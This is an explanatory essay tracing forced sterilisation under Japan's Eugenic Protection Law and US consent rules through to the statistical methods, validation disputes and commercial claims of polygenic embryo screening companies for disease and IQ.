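Japan enacted its Eugenic Protection Law amid worries about rapid postwar population growth. The law's first article stated the aim of preventing "the increase of the inferior descendants". JURIST's *Japan court orders compensation in forced sterilization case* (2023) says the law allowed compulsory sterilisation of people with hereditary diseases, people whose relatives had such diseases, and people with leprosy, which is an infection.

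In Japan, doctors applied to a prefectural board, which could order sterilization for someone unable to consent. Its members could include other doctors, judges, prosecutors and local officials. A parliamentary investigation counted 24,993 operations, according to BioEdge's *Details of Japan’s experiment with eugenic sterilization released*. The youngest patients were a boy and a girl aged nine. Health authorities had told local officials that they could deceive patients with hereditary diseases. Some operations went ahead without formal approval, so even complete board records would omit them.

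JURIST's *Japan top court finds forced sterilisation law unconstitutional* (2024) cites government figures showing that 16,500 of Japan's 25,000 operations were done without consent, though news reports often describe all of them as forced. About 70% of those 16,500 patients were women. The remaining operations had consent on paper, which does not show how freely people gave it. In one case that reached court, doctors made a pregnant woman have an abortion and then sterilised her because her first child had a disability.

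Japan's parliament removed the eugenic provisions in 1996 and renamed the law the Maternal Protection Law, but offered the victims nothing. A woman in her sixties from Miyagi prefecture, who had been sterilised as a teenager, was the first to sue the state for compensation. In 2019, while her case and others were in court, parliament passed a law that offered an apology and ¥3.2 million (about $28,000) to each sterilised person. Roughly halfway through the five-year application period, only 3.8% of victims had received payment, according to Tansa's *Despite legislation, only 3.8% of Japan’s sterilization victims have received remediation*. Most prefectures made no effort to contact victims, some of whom did not know they had been sterilised.

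In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1948 law had violated the constitution and ordered the government to compensate the plaintiffs. Most of the claims were past a 20-year limit, which the government had invoked, but the court held that applying it would be gravely unjust. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida apologised to victims two weeks later.

A new compensation law took effect in Japan on 17 January 2025. It pays ¥15 million to each sterilised person, ¥5 million to a spouse and ¥2 million to someone who had an abortion without consent (The Japan Times, 2025). If the sterilised person and the spouse have both died, their families can claim. Applicants get free legal help.

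Adnkronos' *Takaichi Meets with Forced Sterilization Victims* reports that the authorities had certified 1,560 cases by the end of November 2025. Officials estimate that about 25,000 people were sterilised and 59,000 had abortions under the old law, so the certified cases were less than 2% of the combined total. Many victims have died, but deaths alone do not explain the low number, because the families of sterilised people can now apply. After the plaintiffs met Prime Minister Takaichi in January 2026, Koji Niisato, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that some people may not have heard of the law and that others may still feel unable to speak out.

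### Consent rules after the boards

Legislatures closed these programmes, and none ended because a board had found and corrected its own mistakes. It was mainly courts, journalists and victims who later established what had gone wrong.

The legal protections that followed dealt mostly with consent. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled, in Re Eve, that courts could not authorise non-medical sterilisation of people unable to consent. North Carolina's 2003 repeal left an exception only for medical need.

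The main American rules on sterilisation grew out of a case that involved no eugenics board. In 1973 a federally funded family planning clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilisation of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged fourteen and twelve. Their mother, who could not read, had marked a consent form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. In Relf v. Weinberger (1974), federal judge Gerhard Gesell found that federal programmes had paid for the sterilisation of 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year, and that officials had coerced some of them by threatening to withdraw welfare benefits. He barred the use of federal family planning money to sterilise children or adults who could not legally consent.

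The federal government issued detailed rules in 1978. For sterilisations that it funds, including those under Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes:

- The patient must be at least 21, mentally competent and not confined in an institution.
- Staff must explain the operation and its alternatives, and say that refusing will not cost the patient any benefits.
- The patient must sign a standard form at least 30 days, and no more than 180 days, before the operation. The minimum falls to 72 hours for a premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery.

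Many obstetricians now object to the waiting period because it can prevent women on Medicaid from having a sterilisation they want right after giving birth, while privately insured women face no federal waiting period.

These rules address sterilisation by force, deception or pressure. Under them, Muir would have been too young for a federally funded operation, and a social worker could not lawfully have threatened the Cox family's benefits. But the rules do not require anyone to check predictions about heredity. A doctor could persuade a competent woman of 25 to be sterilised by giving her a mistaken forecast about her future children, and neither the age limit nor the waiting period would reveal the mistake.

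## Genomic Prediction and Orchid: scoring embryos for disease risk

Polygenic embryo screening also offers forecasts to willing patients. Parents ask for the scores and choose the embryo, and no official proposes or orders anything. But the company selling the scores decides which diseases to score, how to calculate the risks and how to present them. Such scores came on the market in 2019, and Genomic Prediction, a New Jersey company, was among the first to sell them. Orchid, a California company, followed in 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

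One of Genomic Prediction's early customers was a couple whose son had developed type 1 diabetes at age three. Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2020) report in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* that the couple had four chromosomally normal embryos, two of which the company classed as high-risk for the disease. To classify an embryo this way, a laboratory has to read its DNA, calculate a score from it and convert the score into a risk.

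### Reading the DNA of a few cells

A biopsy of about three to seven cells contains too little DNA to read directly, so the laboratory first copies the DNA many times, a step called amplification.

Copying DNA causes errors. *Genome-wide karyomapping accurately identifies the inheritance of single-gene defects* explains that one of the two parental copies sometimes fails to amplify, which geneticists call allele dropout. An embryo with one A and one G at one position in the genome may then seem to have two As, and its score will be slightly wrong. As in chromosome tests, the tested cells may also differ from the rest of the embryo.

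The laboratory then reads the copied DNA. Genomic Prediction uses a chip that tests a fixed set of known variants, while Orchid sequences the whole genome. Orchid says it reads 99.6% of an embryo's genome and that other tests typically read less than 1%, though it measured the 99.6% figure on standard reference samples. Sequencing helps most with rare variants and new mutations, which can cause single-gene diseases. Polygenic scores rely mainly on common variants, so the extra coverage matters less for them.

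Laboratories can correct many errors by using the parents' DNA. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on a patchwork of the two, so an embryo's genome consists almost entirely of long stretches from four known sequences. The laboratory only has to work out which sequence each stretch came from. If neighbouring variants show that a stretch came from the mother's second copy, the laboratory can use that copy to fill in a missing DNA letter. Without the parents' DNA, it has to guess missing variants from patterns common in the population, and may miss a rare harmful one.

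Kumar, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-genome risk prediction of common diseases in human preimplantation embryos*, tested this kind of reconstruction on 110 embryos from ten couples. Most of the researchers worked for MyOme and Natera, two genetic testing companies. They compared ten of the embryos with the children born from them. In day-five biopsies, 99.0% to 99.4% of the variants used in the scores matched the children's. The embryos' and children's scores also agreed closely (r² = 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

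Genomic Prediction reports 99.6% accuracy after corrections based on parents and sibling embryos (Tellier, Eccles and colleagues, 2021, *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*). Orchid's staff made a comparison like Kumar's, using blood from the umbilical cord. In *Concordance of whole-genome amplified embryonic DNA with the subsequently born child*, Li, Giardina and colleagues (2024) found that the polygenic scores agreed and that the embryo test had detected all five of the child's confirmed new mutations.

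Companies did nearly all of this work and studied few children, but the results are consistent. A laboratory can give an embryo almost the same score as it would give the child. This does not establish whether the score predicts disease.

### How a computer learns the weights

The score itself is a simple weighted sum. Machine learning comes in when the company chooses the weights.

The raw results of a GWAS make poor weights. The study tests variants one at a time, but people inherit neighbouring variants together, so adding up the raw results would count the same effect several times. Many small associations are also due to chance.

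Genomic Prediction deals with this through a method called LASSO, a form of penalised regression. The computer looks for the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (yᵢ − Sᵢ)² over all people + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₙ|)

Here yᵢ is 1 if person i has the disease and 0 if not, Sᵢ is that person's score, and each β is the weight of one variant. The first part measures how badly the scores fit the data. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. LASSO shrinks all the weights and sets the weakest to zero. If the variants were uncorrelated and the penalty took 0.03 off each weight, a raw weight of 0.10 would become 0.07 and one of 0.02 would become 0.

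Treff and colleagues started with the 50,000 variants most strongly associated with each disease in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. They set aside 500 people to choose the penalty and kept all the sibling pairs for the final test. Ernst Rüdin did no such final test in his study of manic depression.

Other methods, such as LDpred2 and SBayesRC, use Bayesian shrinkage. They start from an assumption about how large the true effects are likely to be, usually that most are tiny or zero, and adjust it in the light of the data. In the simplest version,

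new weight = raw weight × v ÷ (v + e)

where v is the variance of the true effects and e is the variance of the error in the estimate. If v and e are equal, the method halves the raw weight. In a study four times as large, e falls to a quarter and the method keeps 80% of the raw weight. LDpred2 also allows for many variants having no effect at all.

SBayesRC adds functional annotations, which label what a piece of DNA does, such as helping to switch a gene on. Variants in functional DNA are more likely to have a real effect, so the method shrinks their weights less. Some annotations come from neural networks trained to predict gene activity from DNA sequence. In *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, Herasight, a competitor of both companies, says it used annotations to set weights for about 7.3 million variants.

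How much of this counts as AI depends on the definition. Tellier and colleagues describe the methods as machine learning, and LASSO is a standard machine-learning technique. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, a geneticist's critique, says there is "very little AI involved", because the methods are forms of regression and the final score is a weighted sum or very close to one. Both descriptions are fair. A deep neural network could replace the sum and learn, for example, that two variants matter only in combination, but it would improve prediction only if such combinations were important and there were enough data to detect them.

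Some fertility clinics use a different kind of AI, which estimates from photographs or videos how likely each embryo is to implant. It doesn't read DNA or predict the child's later health. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between embryos' visual grades and their breast cancer scores, so the embryo with the best visual grade is often not the one with the lowest cancer score. A randomised trial can show within months whether image grading leads to more pregnancies, but a trial of disease scores would have to follow the children for decades.

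### From a score to a risk

A score has no natural unit, so the company has to convert it into a probability of disease. Researchers commonly use the liability-threshold model, which assumes that everyone has some liability to a disease, made up of genetic and environmental influences, and that people whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill. In the model, liability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a disease that affects 5% of people, the threshold is 1.645, because 5% of the curve lies above that point.

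The polygenic score accounts for only part of liability. If it accounts for a share r², the risk for an embryo with score s (measured in units of liability) is

risk = 1 − Φ((threshold − s) ÷ √(1 − r²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. Take a disease with a prevalence of 5% and a score with an r² of 10%.

| Embryo's score | Risk of the disease |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | 0.8% |
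| Average | 4.1% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 14.3% |

The highest of these scores carries more than 17 times the risk of the lowest, yet about six in seven people with the highest score never get the disease. With real scores, too, most high scorers never get the disease. *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection* (Grebe, Khushf and colleagues, 2024) discusses coronary artery disease, for which prediction works comparatively well. More than half of the people in the top tenth of scores are never diagnosed with it, while 16% of those in the bottom tenth are diagnosed.

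### Picking the lowest score or rejecting the highest

Doctors who use polygenic scores for adults mostly look for people at very high risk. Genomic Prediction at first did much the same with embryos, classing those in the top 2% of scores as high-risk. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) calculated how much this would help. They compared two strategies for a couple with five embryos, any of which could become a baby. In the first, the couple rejects embryos in the top 2% and picks at random from the rest. In the second, they pick the embryo with the lowest score.

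| Prevalence of the disease | Share of liability the score accounts for | Relative risk reduction from rejecting the top 2% | Relative risk reduction from picking the lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Under 10% | About 50% |
| 1% | 30% | 20% | About 80% |
| 20% | 30% | 3% | More than 20% |

In 2021, the upper limit for most diseases was about 10%, and Lencz and colleagues treated 30% as the realistic maximum for the foreseeable future.

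Rejecting the embryos with the highest scores does little to prevent disease because most people who get a disease do not have extreme scores. Under the same bell-curve model, fewer than one in ten couples with five embryos would even have one in the top 2% for any given disease.

Picking the embryo with the lowest score always makes use of the differences between embryos, even though these are small. The variance of scores among siblings is half that in the population. With an r² of 10%, the standard deviation among siblings is √0.05, or 0.22 units of liability. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which lowers liability by 0.26. For a disease with a prevalence of 5%, this brings the risk below 3%, because many people who become ill are only just above the threshold.

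Doctors diagnose some diseases by a fairly arbitrary threshold, such as the cholesterol level they call high. Lencz and colleagues estimate that choosing among five embryos could cut the risk of high cholesterol by 40% to 60%, depending on the cutoff. But many people who avoided the diagnosis would have levels only slightly below the cutoff, so the percentage overstates the benefit to their health.

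To check the model, the researchers simulated embryos from the genomes of people with and without schizophrenia or Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos lowered the risk by up to about 45%, slightly less than the model predicted. This supports the model's calculations of how risk is inherited, but the embryos were virtual and their disease risks came from another statistical model.

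### What a 35% reduction means for type 1 diabetes

A large relative risk reduction can be a very small absolute one. ASRM gives the example of type 1 diabetes, for which screening offers parents of European ancestry a relative reduction of 35%. About 0.34% of people in the United States have the disease, so the absolute reduction is

0.34% × 0.35 = 0.12 percentage points

The child's risk of the disease falls from 0.34% to 0.22%, so about 830 couples would have to use the test to prevent one case.

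Similarly, Lencz and colleagues calculate a 52% relative reduction in schizophrenia risk with five embryos, but since at most 1% of people develop the illness, the absolute reduction is about half a percentage point. Type 2 diabetes affects more than 20% of Americans at some point in their lives, so a relative reduction of 43% would lower the absolute risk by more than eight percentage points, but that reduction assumes a better score than anyone had in 2021. In *What's the use?*, a commentary on the study, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) concluded that polygenic screening has few benefits.

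Tellier and colleagues answer that the average family is the wrong comparison. They put the risk of schizophrenia in families with a history of it at 11%, so halving it would lower the risk by more than five percentage points. Lencz and colleagues' model supports this point. It estimates that if one parent has a disease with a prevalence of 5%, picking the embryo with the lowest risk score out of five lowers the child's risk from 10.0% to 5.8%. The couple with the diabetic son also had more to gain than the 0.12 points of an average couple. But companies also sell the test to people with no family history, and Treff and colleagues recommend it for them.

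### One number for many diseases

Parents who screen for a dozen diseases may find that each embryo is best for some and worst for others. Genomic Prediction therefore combines the risks into an Embryo Health Score. Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, give the formula for an index of 20 diseases:

index = sum over diseases of (years of life lost to the disease × (average risk − embryo's risk))

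Suppose one disease shortens life by ten years, and an embryo's risk of it is 3% instead of the average 5%. The lower risk adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 years to the embryo's index. If another disease shortens life by five years and the embryo's risk is 24% instead of the average 20%, the higher risk subtracts 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 years. The embryo's index is then zero, the same as for an embryo with average risks for both.

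The weights also determine which diseases count as most unwanted. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that seldom kills, has no weight in the index, and a disease that causes decades of pain without shortening life would have none either. Widen and colleagues call their choice of diseases "partly idiosyncratic" because it depended on which scores worked well. But parents can ignore the index and look at the risk of each disease.

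Pleiotropy could undermine any such choice, because a variant that lowers the risk of one disease may raise the risk of another. According to Lencz and colleagues, negative genetic correlations between diseases are uncommon and typically about −0.1. They estimated that, at this correlation, choosing the embryo with the lowest risk of one disease from a group of five would raise the risk of the other by about 6% in relative terms, for example from 5% to 5.3%. At −0.3, the strongest negative correlation they found in published reports, the rise could reach 16% to 22% for diseases with a prevalence of 5% or less.

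Widen and colleagues found that the scores for their 20 diseases were mostly unrelated or slightly positively correlated. Selecting people with a high index did not clearly raise the risk of any of the 20, and the researchers found no convincing sign of harm among 11 other diseases. So pleiotropy seems to be a modest problem for the diseases tested, but these studies cannot rule out effects on unmeasured conditions and traits.

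A more immediate danger is that a polygenic score can miss a single variant with a large effect. Kumar and colleagues describe a couple with a harmful BRCA1 variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. Of the couple's 20 chromosomally normal embryos, 13 inherited it. Fourteen embryos had a below-average polygenic score for breast cancer, but nine of those carried the variant. If the couple had relied on the polygenic score alone, they could easily have chosen a high-risk embryo. Orchid tests for such variants in the same biopsy.

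### Families of other ancestries

How well risk scores transfer between ancestry groups limits what companies can offer. In 2020 Genomic Prediction scored embryos of European ancestry for 11 conditions but those of Asian ancestry for only three: type 2 diabetes, high cholesterol and high blood pressure. Orchid's *Type 1 Diabetes Whitepaper* says the company offers its type 1 diabetes score only to people of European ancestry because it may be less accurate for others.

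The loss of accuracy varies by trait. Herasight estimates that if both parents have type 2 diabetes, choosing among ten embryos would lower the child's risk from 50% to between 30% and 38%, depending on ancestry. Scores for traits that depend heavily on social circumstances lose more accuracy. The Infinitesimal cites a study in which a score developed in Britain accounted for 3.0% of the variation in educational attainment among British people, 1.6% among people from Poland, 0.2% among people from China and almost none among people from Nigeria.

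Recalibrating a score on local data does not always help much. Among Chinese sisters, Wang and colleagues' best breast cancer score, which was adapted for East Asians, had an AUROC of 0.60, while the European score reached 0.58. That difference is well within the margin of error. Larger databases outside Europe should improve the scores, but companies cannot assume that a score works equally well for every couple.

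### Too few embryos and failed transfers

Few couples have the five embryos assumed in the calculations. At the Changsha hospital, Wang and colleagues counted the embryos fit for transfer in 4,382 cycles in which patients had only the standard chromosome test. The average was 1.7 per cycle, and only 28% of cycles produced three or more. Selection is impossible with one embryo, and choosing the lower-scoring of two gives, on average, slightly less than half the advantage of choosing the lowest-scoring of five.

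The embryo with the lowest score may also fail to implant. Suppose a couple has five embryos and transfers them one at a time, from lowest score to highest, and each has a 50% chance of producing a baby. Among couples who have a baby, the average advantage in score is about 43% smaller than if the first transfer always worked. Lencz and colleagues leave this out because they assume every embryo would lead to a birth.

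ASRM worries that couples will go through more IVF cycles to get a better-scoring embryo, or feel uneasy about the embryos they already have. In the first published case of polygenic screening, the couple decided not to transfer any embryo.

Younger couples without fertility problems would have more embryos, but they would take on the risks of IVF only for the test. Grebe and colleagues say these risks include pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), premature birth and a higher rate of birth defects. The evidence on the biopsy is mixed. Lencz and colleagues cite several studies that found no effect on implantation or live births, and others that linked the biopsy to premature birth and pre-eclampsia.

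### How the companies tested their scores

Companies test their scores on adults with known medical histories, because testing them on embryos would mean waiting decades for diseases to appear. Siblings make the best test because embryos from one couple are genetically siblings. Treff and colleagues took 11,883 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, selected the one with the better genetic index in each pair, and compared the selected siblings with a random choice. The selected siblings had lower rates of all 11 diseases. Munday and Savulescu (2021), in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, report relative reductions ranging from 4% for testicular cancer to 46.9% for heart attacks.

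This is much stronger evidence than the Eugenics Record Office had, because the siblings' data were not used to set the weights and the comparison removes most effects of family background. But not all of the reductions were statistically significant, and those for melanoma and testicular cancer could easily have been due to chance. The heart attack figure also looks too high. Lencz and colleagues' model gives a reduction of about 20% in many scenarios when choosing between two, and when Widen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a newer index, they needed groups of five unrelated people to get above 40%.

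The 2022 study, also by people connected with Genomic Prediction, was broader, and its results were less favorable. Its scores had AUROCs between 0.53 for major depression and 0.69 for Alzheimer's disease. Among groups of five unrelated people, choosing the person with the best index significantly lowered the risk of 15 of the 20 diseases. Widen and colleagues call the results from 21,539 pairs of siblings inconclusive for some diseases. Herasight counts 11 such diseases, including breast cancer, which had passed the test in 2020, and says Genomic Prediction still sold screening for many of them.

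Herasight has a commercial interest in this criticism. The test included few cases of the rare diseases, and it used the combined index, which gives some diseases hardly any weight. An inconclusive result does not show that a score is useless, but a company that sells a prediction needs positive evidence for it.

Herasight also objects to a calculator on Genomic Prediction's website, which showed the benefit of "selecting from 5 embryos" but based the figure on five unrelated people. Siblings differ less, so Herasight estimates that the advertised 38% reduction in type 2 diabetes risk should have been about 27%. From a starting risk of 30%, the child's risk would fall to 22%, not 19%. Genomic Prediction did say further down the page that couples could expect "somewhat smaller risk reductions" in IVF.

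The dispute with Orchid concerns Alzheimer's disease. Orchid reported how well its model identified people with the disease, but the model used their age as well as their genetic score. Age predicts Alzheimer's well but cannot distinguish one embryo from another. Orchid replied that it had used the same measure and additional factors as the academic study it was comparing itself with. After Herasight's article in July 2025, Orchid added a figure without age, an AUROC of 0.724. Herasight points out that the academic score reached 0.745 on the same basis, and that Orchid did not report this.

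At that time Orchid had published within-family validation for six of the 12 diseases it offered. Herasight reports that 16 of its own 17 disease scores, all except osteoporosis, predicted as well within families as between them. It also says its scores account for more than 15% of liability for type 2 diabetes, prostate cancer, high blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease. If so, the 10% limit of 2021 is out of date for those diseases. Herasight, too, tested its own scores, and the most detailed outside check on each seller has come from a competitor.

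### What is on sale, and when anyone will know

By August 2026 Orchid offered scores for 18 conditions. For each, its website gives the average lifetime risk and the risk at the 97.7th percentile, two standard deviations above average.

| Condition | Average lifetime risk | Risk at the 97.7th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 35.7% | 76.5% |
| Coronary artery disease | 27.0% | 56.7% |
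| Breast cancer | 13.0% | 34.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 9.5% | 36.1% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The table gives absolute risks, which is better than relative ones alone. But it compares the average with an extreme that few couples will find among their embryos, and it does not show how much a typical couple would gain by choosing.

The figures also depend on how good the scores are. Under the liability-threshold model, a 76.5% risk of type 2 diabetes at that percentile requires a score that accounts for roughly a quarter of liability. In 2025 Herasight estimated from Orchid's published results that its score accounted for about 5%, which would put the risk at about 53%. Orchid may have since improved the score, or it may calculate risk differently. Orchid's *Whitepapers* page lists a validation study for each of the 18 scores, all using data from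 UK Biobank.

Genomic Prediction now operates as LifeView. NPR reported in May 2026 that polygenic screening can cost up to $50,000, on top of thousands of dollars for IVF. ASRM says insurance does not cover the screening. The companies told NPR that their estimates are state-of-the-art and carefully validated, and that people at first condemned IVF and early genetic testing too.

The oldest children born after polygenic screening are still in primary school. Most of the diseases the companies screen for appear in middle or old age, so the first real results for heart disease or Alzheimer's are at least forty years away. By then diets, treatments and the scores will have changed. The adults in Widen and colleagues' test were about 70 on average and grew up in a very different environment from today's newborns.

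Type 1 diabetes often begins in childhood, so researchers could check sooner whether embryo screening reduces it. But to detect a fall in risk from 0.34% to 0.22% by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 30,000 children who were screened as embryos and as many who weren't. So far there are at most a few hundred screened children.

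## Herasight and Nucleus: scoring embryos for intelligence

The companies Herasight and Nucleus Genomics also rank embryos by predicted intelligence. They build these predictions much as they build disease scores, but the predictions are harder to check because it is difficult to separate the effects of genes on intelligence test scores from those of homes and schools.

Nucleus, based in New York, first offered an IQ prediction for adults, then launched its embryo service in June 2025. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* lists height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence among Nucleus's predictions, alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF, for up to 20 embryos, according to Komando (2026) in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*. Herasight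 entered the market in July 2025 with a score that it said could add six to nine IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### How many points selection adds

The gain from selection is the difference between the expected IQ of the highest-scoring embryo and that of an average embryo from the same parents. For n embryos,

gain = 15 × δ × √½ × E(n)

- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population.
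- δ is the direct effect, measured here in standard deviations. If one sibling's score is one standard deviation higher than the other's, that sibling's ability is on average δ standard deviations higher.
- √½, or about 0.71, allows for the narrower spread of scores among siblings.
- E(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

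Herasight estimates δ at 0.448. For five embryos the gain is therefore 15 × 0.448 × 0.71 × 1.16, or about 5.5 points.

| Estimate | Direct effect (δ) | Gain from the best of 5 | Gain from the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | about 0.2 | about 2.5 points | about 3 points |
| Herasight, 2026 | 0.448 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Nucleus's Vitruvian model, 2026 | 0.436 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |

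Each additional embryo raises E(n) by less than the one before. With Herasight's δ, two embryos give a gain of 2.7 IQ points and twenty give 8.9, so the promised six to nine points correspond to six to twenty embryos. Futurism describes a Herasight calculator in which users enter the parents' ancestry, the family's average IQ and an embryo count from 3 to 20.

Karavani and colleagues, a team led by the statistical geneticist Shai Carmi, published their estimate in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). A news report on the team's conference presentation of the calculation, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, called the gains slight. Gwern's *Embryo selection* had already estimated a similar gain of about three IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016. The gain fell to less than one point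 after allowing for the eggs, embryos and pregnancies that fail in a real IVF cycle. Gwern also estimated that a perfect score based on common variants could add nine points.

In Manifold's *Embryo Selection and Frontier Genomics with Dr. Alex Young*, Alex Young, a geneticist at Herasight, says the academic papers of 2018 and 2019 were too pessimistic, because larger datasets were bound to improve the scores. If the companies' results are right, both δ and the gain have more than doubled since then.

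### Nucleus's 14 points

In September 2026, Nucleus said its new Vitruvian models could find a 14-point IQ gap between embryos. Komando quotes the founder's pitch: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too."

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports figures from Nucleus's technical document. The expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos is 14.3 IQ points in a group of ten and 10.8 in a group of five.

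But couples who do not buy the test pick more or less at random for intelligence, so on average they get an average embryo, not the worst one. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos is twice the gain from choosing the highest over an average one. Nucleus's own document gives that gain as about 7.2 points.

The formula gives nearly the same result. According to Radar Digital, the model accounted for about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability when Nucleus tested it on family members. Setting δ to the square root of 0.19, or 0.436, gives a gain of 7.1 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and a gap of 14.2 points between the best and worst. Komando mentions an outside analysis that put the real advantage closer to five points, which is about what the formula gives for five embryos.

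The advertising industry's self-regulator recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

Nucleus tested its models on about 40,000 siblings from UK Biobank. The intelligence result is probably based on far fewer people, because Herasight found only 4,642 sibling pairs of European ancestry in the same database in which both siblings had taken the main reasoning test.

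### How Herasight tested its score

Herasight calls its intelligence score CogPGT. Its researchers described the score in a preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, and published the full paper in the journal *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities* in April 2026.

They trained the score mainly on a UK Biobank test of 13 verbal and numerical questions, which 182,276 people outside the sibling sample had taken. To include more of the data, they used a neural network to estimate missing results on the database's cognitive tests from facts such as people's occupation and social position. They then added results from GWAS of related traits. They left out educational attainment, the trait with the largest studies, because its scores lose much of their accuracy within families. UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine reports that the latest education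 score accounts for about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

Estimating test results from people's occupations could make the score partly reflect social advantage. The researchers guarded against this by testing the score on siblings' actual test results. They kept all UK Biobank siblings out of the training data and also tested the score on siblings from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows American children from the age of nine or ten.

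| | UK Biobank | ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling pairs | 4,642 | 736 |
| Measure of ability | 13 questions, taking a few minutes | A combination of ten tests |
| Association without comparing siblings | 0.406 | 0.380 |
| Direct effect | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Reliability of the measure | 0.607 | 0.803 |
| Direct effect after correction | 0.456 | 0.408 |

In UK Biobank, the direct effect was 88% of the association found without comparing siblings. The score accounts for 12.6% of the variation, which is the square of the direct effect of 0.355.

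The correction in the last row allows for unreliable tests. People who take a short test twice often get different results because of luck, tiredness or a few lucky guesses. An embryo's genes cannot predict any of that, so a noisy test makes a score look worse than it is. The standard correction divides by the square root of the test's reliability:

0.355 ÷ √0.607 = 0.456

Combining the corrected results from the two samples, with more weight on the larger, gives 0.448. Without the correction, the UK Biobank result would mean gains of 4.4 points from five embryos and 5.8 from ten, so the correction accounts for about a fifth of the claimed gain.

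The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents presumably care about a child's ability rather than a single test result. But it assumes that whatever stays the same between two sittings is general ability, when it could also include a narrower skill, such as being good with numbers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a statistical model that extracts what several different tests have in common. This gave direct effects of 0.439 in UK Biobank and 0.435 in ABCD, so the correction does not seem to have inflated the result much.

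### Do the scores lose more within families?

*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger drop. It used data on 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. Non-identical twins are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings but are the same age. About 1,000 complete pairs had results for general cognitive ability at each age from 7 to 25.

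Roughly half of the association between the scores and cognitive and educational traits disappeared when the researchers compared twins within the same family. The families' social and economic status largely accounted for this drop. For height and body mass index, most of the association remained.

If Herasight's score also lost half of its corrected association of 0.521, δ would be about 0.26, and the gain would be 3.2 points with five embryos and 4.2 with ten.

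How the score was built probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Lin and colleagues took their intelligence score from a large 2018 GWAS. Herasight used results from the same GWAS to build a second, public version of its own score, and reports that this version also kept most of its accuracy among UK Biobank siblings. Okbay and colleagues, who ran the largest education GWAS, found in 2022 that the direct effect of a polygenic score on IQ was about 80% of the uncorrected association.

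The difference may come from who was tested. The twin study is representative of its generation in the UK, whereas UK Biobank's volunteers tend to be healthier and better educated than average. Herasight argues that this makes its estimate of the direct effect too low, if anything. People with low ability seldom volunteer, so when both siblings in a family volunteered, the one with the lower score has probably done better than the score predicted. This is plausible, but a sample with few disadvantaged families would also show less of the association that comes from differences between families, which would make the drop look smaller than it is in the general population.

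A couple choosing an embryo needs to know δ, which Herasight measured directly in siblings. The size of the drop does not matter to them in itself. The results from Lin and colleagues therefore do not refute the figure of 0.355 for UK Biobank, but they make it less certain that a family elsewhere would get the same benefit.

Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. Herasight funded its own study, and all the study's authors are employees who own shares in the company. Turkheimer writes in *The New Eugenics Companies* that the psychologist Robert Plomin, one of Lin's co-authors, is a consultant to Nucleus. But the finding by Lin and colleagues hardly helps a company that sells intelligence scores.

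### Gusev's ceiling

Before Nucleus began scoring embryos, the geneticist Sasha Gusev, who writes The Infinitesimal, made a broader case against predicting IQ from DNA. A genetic score from one of the largest studies of cognitive tests then accounted for 2.9% of the variation in test results, and rare variants in genes added only 0.17%. An education score did better, at about 6%. Gusev expected accuracy to stay near that level for some time.

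Herasight's score accounts for 16.4% of the variation among UK Biobank participants, so this forecast was too low. Gusev's argument about the upper limit is stronger. A 2022 study of siblings estimated that all common variants together could account for 24% of the variation in cognitive ability, but that their direct effects could account for only 14%. The rest came from the influence of relatives, people choosing similar partners, and ancestry that happens to correlate with social position. The 14% is the limit for even a perfect score based on these variants, so more data cannot raise it.

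With a direct share of 14%, δ is 0.374, and the best of ten embryos gains 6.1 points. In a later post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev also puts the maximum gain from ten embryos at about six points.

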